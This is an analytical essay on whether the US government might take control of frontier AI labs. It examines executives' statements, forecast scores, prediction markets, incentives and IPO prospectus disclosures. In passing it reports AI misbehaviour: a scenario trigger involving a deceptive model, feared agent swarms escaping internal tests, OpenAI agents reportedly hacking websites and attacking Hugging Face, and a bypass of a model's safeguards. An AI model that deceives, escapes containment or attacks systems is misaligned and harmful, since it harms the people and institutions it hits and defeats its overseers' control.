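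Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that this would be enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate that agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without arguing for it. If Lifland is right and no agreement follows, a president would have to choose between a safe pace and the lead over China. In *AI 2027*, the president faces that choice and merges the American labs.

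### The case that they are steps toward one

Amodei's law would give the government some of the in-house expertise it now lacks, through an agency that understood frontier training, received reports on every major run, and worked with people who had seen inside the labs. That expertise wouldn't be enough to build a frontier model, but a government project could start from it.

Amodei also wrote in June that the most powerful systems might soon look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that the government might then need more aggressive powers than the ones he proposed, though he didn't say which. The United States made the government the only owner of such materials when it first regulated them in 1946, and it didn't allow private ownership until 1964. Amodei opposes state ownership of Anthropic, but people who accept his comparison could reasonably cite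 this history to argue for it.

Officials might also block a model because they thought it too dangerous for any company to have, while believing that the country needed it. A government laboratory, or a contractor under state direction, would then be an obvious solution. Officials seem more likely to hold both views as models become more capable.

The history of the US railways gives some support to both readings, because regulation didn't lead to a takeover in peacetime but didn't prevent one in an emergency. Congress began regulating the railways in 1887, and they stayed in private hands for thirty years. In December 1917, with the country at war and freight piling up, President Wilson took over their operation. The owners kept their shares, and the government returned the railways to them in 1920.

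Officials could also use a power to block models to control other things labs do. An official who can delay a model worth billions of dollars can ask for something in return for approval, such as looser limits on military use, and a lab in a hurry may agree. The government would then have forced terms on the lab without using the Defense Production Act. Congress could forbid officials to attach unrelated conditions, set deadlines for their decisions and give labs a quick appeal. Amodei's request for a defined process is a start, but the D.C. Circuit's September ruling for the Pentagon suggests that some judges will defer to the government when it cites national security.

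## How have these expectations changed since 2023, and how have they fared?

Until 2026, the people who publicly discussed a US government takeover of AGI development were mostly former lab employees and outsiders. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both addressed it in the spring of 2026, and by that summer they were proposing lesser forms of government control. The table lists 18 of the clearest statements in chronological order.

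| Date | Speaker | Kind of statement | Degree of control | Time named | Trigger named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | Proposal, as one of two options | State direction by several governments | None | Development of superintelligence |
| 2023 | Amodei | Forecast | Unclear ("substantial involvement") | By 2028 | None |
| November 2023 | Hassabis | Preference | International inspection of private labs | None | None |
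| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Forecast | State direction, private staff | 2027 or 2028 | Officials' alarm, perhaps after a scare |
| Early 2025 | Hassabis | Preference | State direction by several governments | None | None |
| March 2025 | Wang, with Hendrycks and Schmidt | Warning | State direction | None | None |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Forecast, as one scenario | Officials and executives share control | October 2027 | Leak about a deceptive model |
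| November 2025 | Altman | Preference | State-owned data centers, private labs | None | Shortage of computing power |
| March 1, 2026 | Altman | Preference and forecast | State direction | None | None |
| March 2026 | Karp | Warning | Full ownership | None | Job losses and refusal to help the military |
| April 2026 | Amodei | Preference against it | Full ownership | None | None |
| June 2026 | Karp | Forecast of what progressives will demand | State shareholding above 50% | June 2028 | Job losses |
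| June 2026 | Amodei | Proposal | Power to block releases | None | Significant risk of catastrophe |
| July 2026 | Altman | Proposal, as reported | State shareholding of 5% | None | None |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | Proposal | Voluntary review, later a power to block | None | Reliable tests |
| October 2026 | Altman | Preference, as reported | International inspection of private labs | None | None |
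| November 2026 | Amodei | Proposal | Power to block training and releases | None | Unacceptable risk |
| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Proposal | Capability limits, enforcer not named | None | A model reaches a threshold |

Seven of these statements are about state direction or full state ownership, whether the speaker wanted, expected or opposed it. One dates from 2023, one from 2024, two from 2025 and three from March and April 2026. Two others come close. *AI 2027* describes shared control, and Karp thought progressives would demand a majority stake.

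The people making these statements changed more than the number of statements did. OpenAI's 2023 text and Hassabis's CERN model both described projects that several governments would share. Before 2026, the only people in the table who discussed an American project were Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo's group, and Wang and his co-authors, none of whom ran a frontier lab at the time. The Cairo Review similarly observes that, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the question had mostly come up in AI safety circles, classified discussions and speculative scenarios.

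It is harder to tell whether leaders now think a takeover is more likely, because that would require at least two comparable estimates from the same person. None of the lab heads in the table has given a numerical estimate. Altman's "doesn't seem super likely" comes closest, but he had made no earlier forecast to compare it with. Karp sounded more certain in June than in March, but in March he was warning about what would happen if companies behaved badly, and in June he was describing the political mood.

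The form of control that leaders discuss has changed more clearly. From June 2026 on, the lab heads mostly talked about who could stop them. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to set up a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers were urging governments, competitors and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. This is a request for less than a takeover, because a government can impose restraint without directing anyone's research.

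### Why leaders began to discuss a takeover

One explanation is that progress in AI changed what leaders believed. This fits their requests for a power to block models, because Amodei said that Mythos had changed his mind about testing. It fits the takeover statements less well. Models kept improving after April 2026, so if progress had prompted those statements, there should have been more of them in the summer and fall. Instead, the lab heads turned to vetoes and inspections. Altman included a merger of the main labs among his three end states in October, but he reportedly preferred an inspectorate.

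Government action explains the timing better. Altman wrote his post two days after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Karp spoke a few days later. On the technology podcast Hard Fork, Kevin Roose said that people he considered "quite serious and credible" had been talking about nationalization for years. Futurism quotes him as worrying that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was "an early dress rehearsal" for it. People were therefore already discussing nationalization, and the dispute gave executives a reason to do so in public.

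Leaders may also have talked about a takeover because people began to ask about it. Altman was answering users on X in March 2026 and Amodei was answering Emily Chang that April, so neither raised the subject unprompted. Interviewers had approached the subject before, when Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei in 2023 about control of superhuman models, but Amodei talked about nationalization only when Chang asked directly whether the government would take over his company.

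The last two explanations are hard to separate, because the dispute gave people a reason to ask about a government takeover. Most likely, the government threatened Anthropic, the public and journalists asked AI executives whether a takeover might follow, and the executives answered. If so, the statements of March and April may reflect views that the executives had held for years, as Altman says he had.

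A list of 18 statements can't show which explanation is right. Altman made or co-wrote six of them and Amodei made four, so a change in what two men chose to talk about could look like a change in the whole industry. The list also over-represents famous remarks. Newspapers repeated Altman's post because it was short and surprising, while a dull answer to the same question on a minor podcast would probably have gone unnoticed. Nor does the list record how often executives avoided the question. To find out, someone would have to go through all of the leaders' interviews since 2023 and record every question about government control, including those that got no real answer, and note who raised the subject.

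### The incident that executives expect

Few of the speakers in the table describe an event that would make the government act. On October 9, 2026, Axios reported that many people in the industry now expect one. Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reprints the article. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with a criminal finding an unexpected use for a model already on the market. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, between April and October 2027.

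The article is sometimes taken to mean that the labs are rehearsing a forced shutdown, but this goes too far. The planners assume that Democrats will "move fast to shut down AI", and they also expect this to be difficult:

- Many members of Congress know little about AI.
- The economy depends heavily on the construction of data centers, so a sudden halt could do a lot of damage.
- Anyone can download capable open-weight models, and a law cannot recall the copies.

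Ya Libnan describes the planning as mainly working through worst cases and hurrying to educate members of Congress. Executives know that regulation has no chance of passing for now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Its account doesn't mention nationalization or practicing how to switch the models off.

The evidence is also weaker than the headline suggests. The insiders are anonymous, and Axios doesn't say how many it spoke to. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises but said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment. Other outlets, such as Bulgaria's Fakti.bg in *AI companies are preparing for a possible catastrophic crisis*, repeated the story but cited only Axios, so they don't independently confirm it.

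Axios had asked AI leaders in the summer about their biggest private fear, and almost all of them named a different danger, a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop (*AI titans' biggest private fear*, 2026). The article called this plausible but not likely. It also cited a study in which 272 researchers estimated a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The two answers are compatible, because people can fear a pandemic most and still expect a cyberattack to come first.

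Different triggers would push the government toward different kinds of control. After a cyberattack, officials would mainly want the power to block dangerous models. Mass layoffs would be more likely to lead to a tax or a public stake. Aschenbrenner's trigger, the discovery that superintelligence is near and that China might get it first, would lead most directly to a takeover, because officials would then want more powerful AI under their own command. The executives in the October article, by contrast, are preparing for a government that wants less AI.

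Smaller incidents have already tested how the government responds. In June 2026, officials restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned them of a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review describes cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvising a decision because nobody had settled who had the authority to make it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, the administration produced a voluntary accord and a task force. Neither incident led to a takeover, but this is weak evidence of what would happen after a catastrophe, because neither did damage like cutting off people's electricity.

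A Democratic aide told Axios that the parties can put their differences aside in a real crisis, citing Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. The government took control of failing companies in 2008, including AIG and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but it didn't take over the vaccine makers in 2020 because they were willing to sell what it needed. An AI lab that causes a disaster might face lawsuits large enough to put it at risk of failure and a government takeover, as happened to AIG.

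Some of the most important changes in AI might not prompt the government to act. Participants in the forecasting workshop on a government project thought that officials could be too slow, partly because an AI system that speeds up research tenfold has no attention-grabbing features. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, this potential slowness was one of their main reasons to doubt that the government would lead such a project.

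### Which forecasts have come true?

Only a few of the statements can be scored fairly, because the rest don't predict an event by a date. In the table below, a forecast is met if its main event happened by its date, even if the details differed. It is partly met if a weaker version or a separate part of the event happened. It is missed if the date passed without the event, and not yet due if the date is after December 2026. Preferences, warnings and proposals are not scored.

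| Forecast | Date given | Record to December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: governments are substantially involved in controlling superhuman models | 2028 | Officials test some models, but the labs control them | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: Washington seriously debates a national AGI project | 2026 or 2027 | A commission that advises Congress recommended one, and a draft bill mentions nationalization, but Trump rejects even federal regulation | Partly met |
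| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project exists | 2027 or 2028 | No project | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon hires the leading lab for cyber operations, data analysis and research | Late 2026 | Pentagon agreements with Anthropic from July 2025 and OpenAI from February 2026 | Met |
| *AI 2027*: the president considers nationalizing the leading lab | February 2027 | Trump has talked about stakes, not a takeover | Not yet due |
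| *AI 2027*: officials and executives manage the leading lab together | October 2027 | No such committee | Not yet due |
| Altman: the world has to answer whether AI companies or governments are more powerful | Spring 2027 | Partly at issue in the Anthropic lawsuits | Not yet due |
| Karp: progressives ask Sanders why he wanted only 50% | June 2028 | Sanders has since proposed a ban on superintelligence | Not yet due |
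| Industry insiders: a major AI incident | April to October 2027 | The period has not begun | Not yet due |

None of the nine forecasts has proved wrong, but seven are not yet due, so this is little evidence of the forecasters' skill. The one that came true was also the easiest, since the Pentagon was already buying AI when Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*. The main test will come in 2027 and 2028, when Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both predict that the government will take charge.

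Altman's view that a government project is unlikely has held up so far, but it can't be judged right or wrong because he gave no date. Amodei's remark in early 2026 about a law on blocking dangerous requests can't be judged either, because he said only that the law might be needed before the end of the year, not that Congress would pass it.

AI has progressed more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario, but the government has acted sooner, evidently without needing superhuman AI as a reason to put pressure on a lab. The Pentagon signed its first large agreement with a frontier lab more than a year before the scenario has it hire one. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, 18 months before the White House in the scenario draws up plans to use it, although he wanted to change contract terms and the fictional officials want data centers.

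### What independent forecasters expect

Forecasting sites have hosted questions about a government takeover since at least 2024, and their users, unlike the lab leaders, give numerical estimates. The broadest question with a reasonable number of participants is Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029?* (2025). In November 2025, 82 forecasters put the chance at 20%, and by June 2026 the figure was 23%.

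The forecast rose by only three points between those two dates, a period that included Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. This slightly understates the change, because the deadline was also getting closer. If the chance of a takeover is the same every year, a probability p over T years implies a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T), which rose from about 7% to about 10%. That increase is much smaller than the change in how much executives talked about the subject.

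On Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events, traders gave a 37% chance in March 2026 that the government would take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030 (PredictMarketCap, *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*, 2026). The price had reached 40% by June, according to Octagon AI, a site that analyzes such markets. Kalshi's question runs a year longer than the one on Metaculus. At the same yearly rate, the 23% on Metaculus would become about 30% by 2030, so the extra year explains a little under half of the gap between them.

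The Kalshi price deserves little weight, because hardly anyone had traded on it. Octagon AI counted 419 contracts, which would cost about $170 at 40 cents each. In April the price fell nine points one day and rose nine points two days later, for no reason anybody could identify.

In November 2024, users of Manifold, a site where people mostly bet with play money, gave a 37% chance that the government would take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030, according to an earlier copy of *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*. By February 2026, the figure had fallen to 21%. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* stood at 14% in April 2026, with about four traders. In December 2024, 69 forecasters gave a 12% chance that a nationalized organization would develop the first AGI, according to Metaculus'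 *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*.

| What would have to happen | Source | Probability and date |
|---|---|---|
| The US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus | 20% in November 2025, 23% in June 2026 |
| It takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi, via Octagon AI and PredictMarketCap | 37% in March 2026, 40% in June 2026 |
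| It takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | Manifold | 37% in November 2024, 21% in February 2026 |
| It takes functional control of Anthropic by the end of 2027 | Manifold | 14% in April 2026 |
| The first AGI comes from a nationalized organization | Metaculus | 12% in December 2024 |
| It leads the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, if someone builds it in the US by 2035 | *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* | 34% in 2025 |

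The numbers are not directly comparable because each question defines control differently. On Manifold, control would include the government forcibly shutting OpenAI down, or officials consistently pressuring its chief executive into serving government objectives, but not an ordinary government contract. The question could therefore resolve yes if the shutdown that executives fear took place, even without any government project.

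The workshop's definition was much stricter because it required the government to acquire the finished model. Daily reports to the White House on a training run and the power to stop it at any time would not be enough. Amodei's November proposal would give officials roughly that much power, so Congress could pass everything he asked for and the outcome forecast at 34% might still not happen.

Definitions matter most for soft nationalization. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) showed a 75% chance of soft nationalization at one or more frontier labs and a 40% chance of hard nationalization. Only two people had answered, so neither number means much, but the gap makes sense because soft nationalization can include measures that many people would call strict regulation. The criteria in Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*,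 for example, include federal licenses for large training runs and mandatory security clearances for some researchers.

These forecasts are also less independent of the leaders' statements than they look. The probability on Manifold's OpenAI question rose 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essays, although the government had done nothing new. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reports that the odds of the government taking a stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18% to 64% over three days in early June 2026, around the time Trump and Sanders were both talking about public stakes in AI companies. By December, the government had announced no stake in OpenAI.

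## What do AI leaders gain by predicting, welcoming or dismissing a takeover?

Forecasters change their estimates when well-known people talk about a government takeover, so it matters whether those people mean what they say. Heads of AI labs have at least eight reasons to talk about government control, regardless of what they expect to happen. The table pairs each reason with an invented remark it might prompt.

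| Incentive | Invented remark | Attitude to a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Military contracts and official goodwill | "Elected governments should be more powerful than companies like ours." | Welcomes state authority in general |
| Share sales and valuation | "This will change everything, and we will be the ones running it." | Dismisses it |
| Keeping staff | "We will never let anybody misuse what you have built." | Resists it, if the staff distrust the government |
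| Rules that burden smaller rivals | "Only strict testing can keep the public safe." | Offers regulation instead |
| Limits on liability | "No insurer can cover this, and the country can't do without it." | Welcomes a partnership |
| Public financing | "Computing power is national infrastructure." | Welcomes state money |
| Deflecting blame | "The government should have been doing this all along." | Welcomes it in hindsight |
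| Warning officials off coercion | "Seize a lab and you will own an empty building." | Predicts that it would fail |

A leader who wants a Pentagon contract has reason to praise state authority, while one about to sell shares has reason to assure investors that the company will stay private. Critics can therefore find a selfish motive for almost anything a lab head says, but a motive alone doesn't make a statement insincere. To judge sincerity, it is more useful to look at timing, documents, and what leaders said when they had the opposite incentive.

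### Money from the government and from investors

Government goodwill is worth far more to AI companies than military contracts, which bring in less money than their prominence suggests. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, but the export restrictions of June 2026 led the company to switch off two models for all its customers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors before its share sale that strong relationships with federal agencies were critical to its business. Competitors also gain when a lab loses the government's favor. Also in June 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

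Altman's post of March 1 fits this incentive, because he spoke up for government authority just after OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract. But pleasing officials was probably not his only aim, because on the morning before the deal he had publicly criticized the Pentagon for threatening Anthropic with the DPA.

People who buy shares in a lab are paying for its future profits, which a takeover could end. Before a share sale, the lab's leaders gain most by saying that AI is enormously powerful and that the company will keep control of it. Investors have reason to doubt that the company will keep control. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene, given how frightening their products are.

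Amodei acted against this incentive in April, when he told Bloomberg that private AI development was "dangerous and unstable". On June 1, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for its share sale (Anthropic, 2026). His comment to Bloomberg was unlikely to raise the share price, since it described the arrangement that possible shareholders would be buying into. His remark that the government should not take Anthropic over would have pleased them more.

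The evidence for the public financing motive is unusually direct. OpenAI's chief financial officer said in 2025 that the company was looking for a government "backstop", then withdrew the remark. The labs differ in how much they need public money. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, although it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Anthropic therefore doesn't need a rescue soon, but it might if its revenue stopped growing.

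Some senior officials have held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about government shareholdings or profit-sharing, according to press reports that Adam Thierer cites for the R Street Institute. Thierer considers such partnerships "soft" nationalization and opposes them even when AI companies propose them. The small public stake that OpenAI has discussed would not raise money for the company, so any gain would be goodwill. The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, whereas OpenAI would give its shares away, according to Tyagi in *OpenAI IPO vs Anthropic IPO*.

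### Staff, lawsuits, blame and threats

AI researchers can easily find another job, so a lab's leaders have to consider how employees will take their public statements. During the Pentagon dispute, outside commentators speculated that some Anthropic employees would resign if the company gave in, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody can test that now, but an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, did quit in September over the danger of the technology. Hiring and keeping researchers may matter more to a lab than a government contract worth under 1% of its revenue.

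This incentive can favor either opposing or welcoming a takeover. Employees who distrust the Trump administration want their leaders to resist a takeover. Others think their companies are moving too fast and might be relieved if a public authority stepped in. A chief executive who employs both groups has good reason to say, as Amodei did, that companies and governments both frighten him.

Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in RedState that AI labs might accept heavy federal oversight in exchange for a cap on damages. If courts could hold a lab fully responsible for everything its AI agents did, a single catastrophe could bankrupt it. Congress has made similar bargains before. It moved many vaccine injury claims into a federal compensation program after lawsuits threatened the supply of vaccines, and in 1957 it limited what the operators of nuclear power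 plants would have to pay after an accident.

Kendal admits that there is "scant evidence" of such a plan, and he quotes no lab asking for protection. But the underlying problem is real. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lab that can't buy insurance will eventually want somebody else to carry the risk, and the government is the obvious candidate. Carrying that risk would also give the government a financial reason to supervise the lab closely.

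Avoiding blame is the hardest motive to test. A chief executive who has publicly asked Congress to give the government power to block dangerous models can say after a disaster that Congress failed to act. But one who sincerely wanted the law would make the same request, so nobody can infer the motive from the request.

Leaders also have an interest in persuading officials that coercion would backfire. On February 26, Amodei called the Pentagon's threats to blacklist Anthropic and to compel it to supply Claude "inherently contradictory", according to O'Brien (2026). He added that Anthropic would help the Pentagon switch suppliers if needed, which made coercion look unnecessary as well as illogical. His argument was self-serving, but Judge Lin made the same point in her ruling six months later. Karp, by contrast, directed his warning about nationalization at the AI companies because he wanted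 them to change their behavior.

### What the critics say, and how the companies reply

In June 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the labs were inviting nationalization by stressing how dangerous AI is while racing to build it. If a company says that its product could kill everyone and that nobody should trust the company to control it alone, people will ask why the company is still in charge. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, similarly writes that if the government ever seizes a lab, the industry may have only itself to blame, because it spent so much energy warning the public.

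Sacks made a different charge after Amodei published his second essay on November 30, calling the plan obvious "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he reasoned that a large lab with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't.

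Suppose complying with the law costs every lab $50 million a year. A lab with revenue of $500 million would spend 10% of it on compliance. Anthropic would spend about 0.14%, based on Mowshowitz's count of about $35 billion in revenue in the year to September 2026.

The revenue and research spending thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt nearly all the businesses Sacks has in mind, which answers part of the objection. If the November law kept those thresholds, the objection would mainly apply to a handful of mid-sized labs trying to catch up. It would still matter, because those labs are Anthropic's most likely future competitors.

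Sacks's two charges are hard to reconcile. In June he thought that talking about danger could get the labs nationalized, and in November he thought it was a way to protect their market. Both can be right if the warnings protect the labs' market before they lead to a takeover, or if the labs have misjudged the risk. But the more likely the warnings are to lead to nationalization, the less sense they make as a business strategy, and the more likely the people giving them are sincere.

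In September the Associated Press asked experts and analysts what the labs had to gain from their warnings. Their answers covered several of the incentives in the table:

- **Investors and elections.** Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook thought the companies wanted to win over investors before their share sales, and to prepare for the midterm elections, after which the Democrats might have more power.
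- **Competitors.** Rolfes also thought that the largest labs were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller ones. If investors and chip suppliers see the leaders as the safest bet, they will favor them.
- **Attention.** Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as the military use of AI to kill.
- **Political will.** Daniel Kokotajlo accused the companies of diverting the public's desire for action instead of using it to do something good.

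Conrad Stosz made the most specific complaint. He used to head CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, and he said the companies were promising to write their own auditing rules and choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from CAISI. Stosz now works for an organization that evaluates models, so he has an interest in who does this work, but he also knows it well. His complaint fits Amodei's September essay better than OpenAI's position, since OpenAI had asked for a stronger CAISI in June. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a federal agency with the power to stop training.

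The companies gave the Associated Press short replies. Anthropic said that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This is true, and it is evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the issue to sell shares. It doesn't rule out regulatory capture, since a company can spend years seeking rules that favor it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and an action that sets back a company's own work is usually better evidence than a statement.

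### How far should a statement move a listener?

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it when it is false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform a listener whose interests partly match the speaker's, but that it conveys less as their interests diverge. A costly signal is an act that would leave somebody who did not hold the belief worse off. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, employers can use a degree to identify capable workers even if the degree teaches nothing, as long as less capable people find it harder to earn.

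Suppose that the head of a lab says, "The government will end up running this." All the numbers that follow are illustrative. A listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the speaker believes it. A sincere speaker, who does believe it, would make the statement 60% of the time and otherwise keep quiet. A strategic speaker, who doesn't believe it but might gain from saying it, would make it 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the speaker is sincere is now

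(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The listener should move from 50% to 60%. That is a real change, but a small one.

Now suppose that the same executive turns down a profitable ten-year contract because the company may not be in private hands for that long. Few people would do this even if they believed it, so put the chance at 30% for a sincere executive. A strategic one would lose the profit for nothing, so put that chance at 5%. The calculation becomes

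(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.86.

The table gives the results for listeners who start out more skeptical or more trusting.

| Belief that the speaker is sincere, at the start | After the statement | After the costly act |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% |
| 80% | 86% | 96% |

The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two chances, which is 1.5 for the statement (60 divided by 40) and 6 for the act (30 divided by 5). So an act that a sincere person would rarely perform can still be strong evidence of sincerity if a strategic person would almost never perform it.

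Repeating a statement adds little, because an executive who gains from saying something once usually gains from saying it again. A listener therefore learns almost nothing new from the fifth interview. Five statements with a ratio of 1.5 would have a combined ratio of about 7.6, higher than the costly act's, only if they were independent.

The listener also has to decide how much the executive's belief should change their own estimate of a takeover. Suppose the listener thinks a takeover is 30% likely if the executive truly expects one and 20% likely otherwise. The statement raises the listener's overall estimate from 25% to 26%. Even the costly act raises it only to a little under 29%, because an executive can sincerely believe something and be wrong. On these assumptions, the 15-point jump on Manifold after Aschenbrenner published his essays was far too large if traders were reacting only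 to his belief that a takeover would happen. The jump is easier to defend if his arguments persuaded them.

### What have the labs done at a cost?

The best-known costly act by a lab is Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms despite Hegseth's threats. The company estimated that refusing could cost it several billion dollars. A company that cared only about money might still have refused, because the contracts themselves were a tiny part of its revenue and accepting the terms might have driven researchers away. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence than the act in the example, but much stronger evidence than a statement in an interview.

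Anthropic's refusal is evidence that its leaders cared about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, or at least about their reputation for caring. It is weak evidence of whether they expected a takeover. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply its product, which Fortune (2026) noted is closer to nationalization than making a company hand over information, as the Biden administration had done. Anthropic's leaders may have doubted that he would go through with it, or they may have thought that giving in would be worse. People who thought a takeover was close, and badly wanted to avoid one, would have had a reason to compromise.

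The training pauses of 2026 also put the labs at a disadvantage, because stopping gives competitors time to catch up. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September, and Anthropic later delayed training its next one. Altman also said that OpenAI would hold off on its share sale because of safety problems, according to a Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial republished in the Times Leader.

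Each of these acts has a less flattering explanation. OpenAI paused in the same month that outsiders revealed its agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. After that, even a company that saw no wider danger would want to show regulators and courts that it was doing something. Delaying a share sale is also a smaller sacrifice when investors are nervous, as they were that September. Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's delay. Mowshowitz also reads its prospectus as saying that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

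That condition makes the charge of regulatory capture hard to settle. A lab that wanted to hold back its competitors would nearly always insist that everyone slow down together, and so would a lab that was truly afraid but expected to achieve nothing by stopping alone. The insistence therefore hardly helps a listener tell which motive a lab has.

The pauses are evidence, at most, of whether the labs sincerely believe AI is dangerous. A person can be terrified of superintelligence and still expect the government to do nothing about it, as many critics of the Trump administration do. Decisions that would turn out badly if a takeover happened are better evidence of what the labs expect from the government.

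Anthropic's long-term computing contracts are weak evidence that it doesn't expect a takeover. It agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX on terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Both agreements extend past 2027 and 2028, when Aschenbrenner expects a government project, so Anthropic evidently plans to be buying its own computing power then. The evidence is weak because a government that took over the lab would need the same computers and would probably take on the contracts, so signing them would not be a costly mistake even if Anthropic expected a takeover.

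The public stake that Altman floated is only a proposal, which OpenAI can withdraw without losing anything. It would be more informative if OpenAI handed the stake over. Giving up 5% of the company makes financial sense for its owners if it reduces the chance of losing everything without compensation from, say, 10% to below about 5%.

Other actions would better show whether a lab expects a takeover. It could ask Congress to set a compensation formula for its shareholders, write into its supply contracts what happens if the state takes control, or start moving its best researchers to a site that meets the government's standards for classified work. Each would take time or money, and none would be much use to a company that expected to stay private.

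### What the prospectuses say about government control

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must follow disclosure rules that don't cover remarks on a podcast. They must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with a prospectus that describes the main risks to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over an important false statement or omission in the registration statement, even if it was an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they checked the document with reasonable care. A law that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits does not apply to a company's first public share sale.

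Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In it, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and concedes that its models may improve faster than it can develop matching safety measures.

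Anthropic tells investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company lists its dispute with the Pentagon, the possible return of export controls, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the White House's framework for reviewing models before release. It also says it expects to continue its political advocacy. That statement is more credible than the same one in an interview, because Anthropic made it to investors, who could lose money from the advocacy and could sue if the statement was misleading.

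Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus differ on whether it mentions a takeover. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists "possible nationalization" and the Pentagon dispute among its political risks. Porcaro, writing two weeks later, suggests that the filing may have left out the risk that the government could try to seize control of the company, though he may have meant a particular kind of seizure that he goes on to describe.

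Porcaro argues that the government could take control of Anthropic for far less than the whole company is worth, by seizing only the special shares held by the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The government can take private property if it pays just compensation. In Porcaro's example of a simple company with 100 million shares at $2 each, it would pay about $200 million for the whole company, or $102 million for a controlling 51%. Anthropic's special shares give their holders control of the company but no right to its profits.

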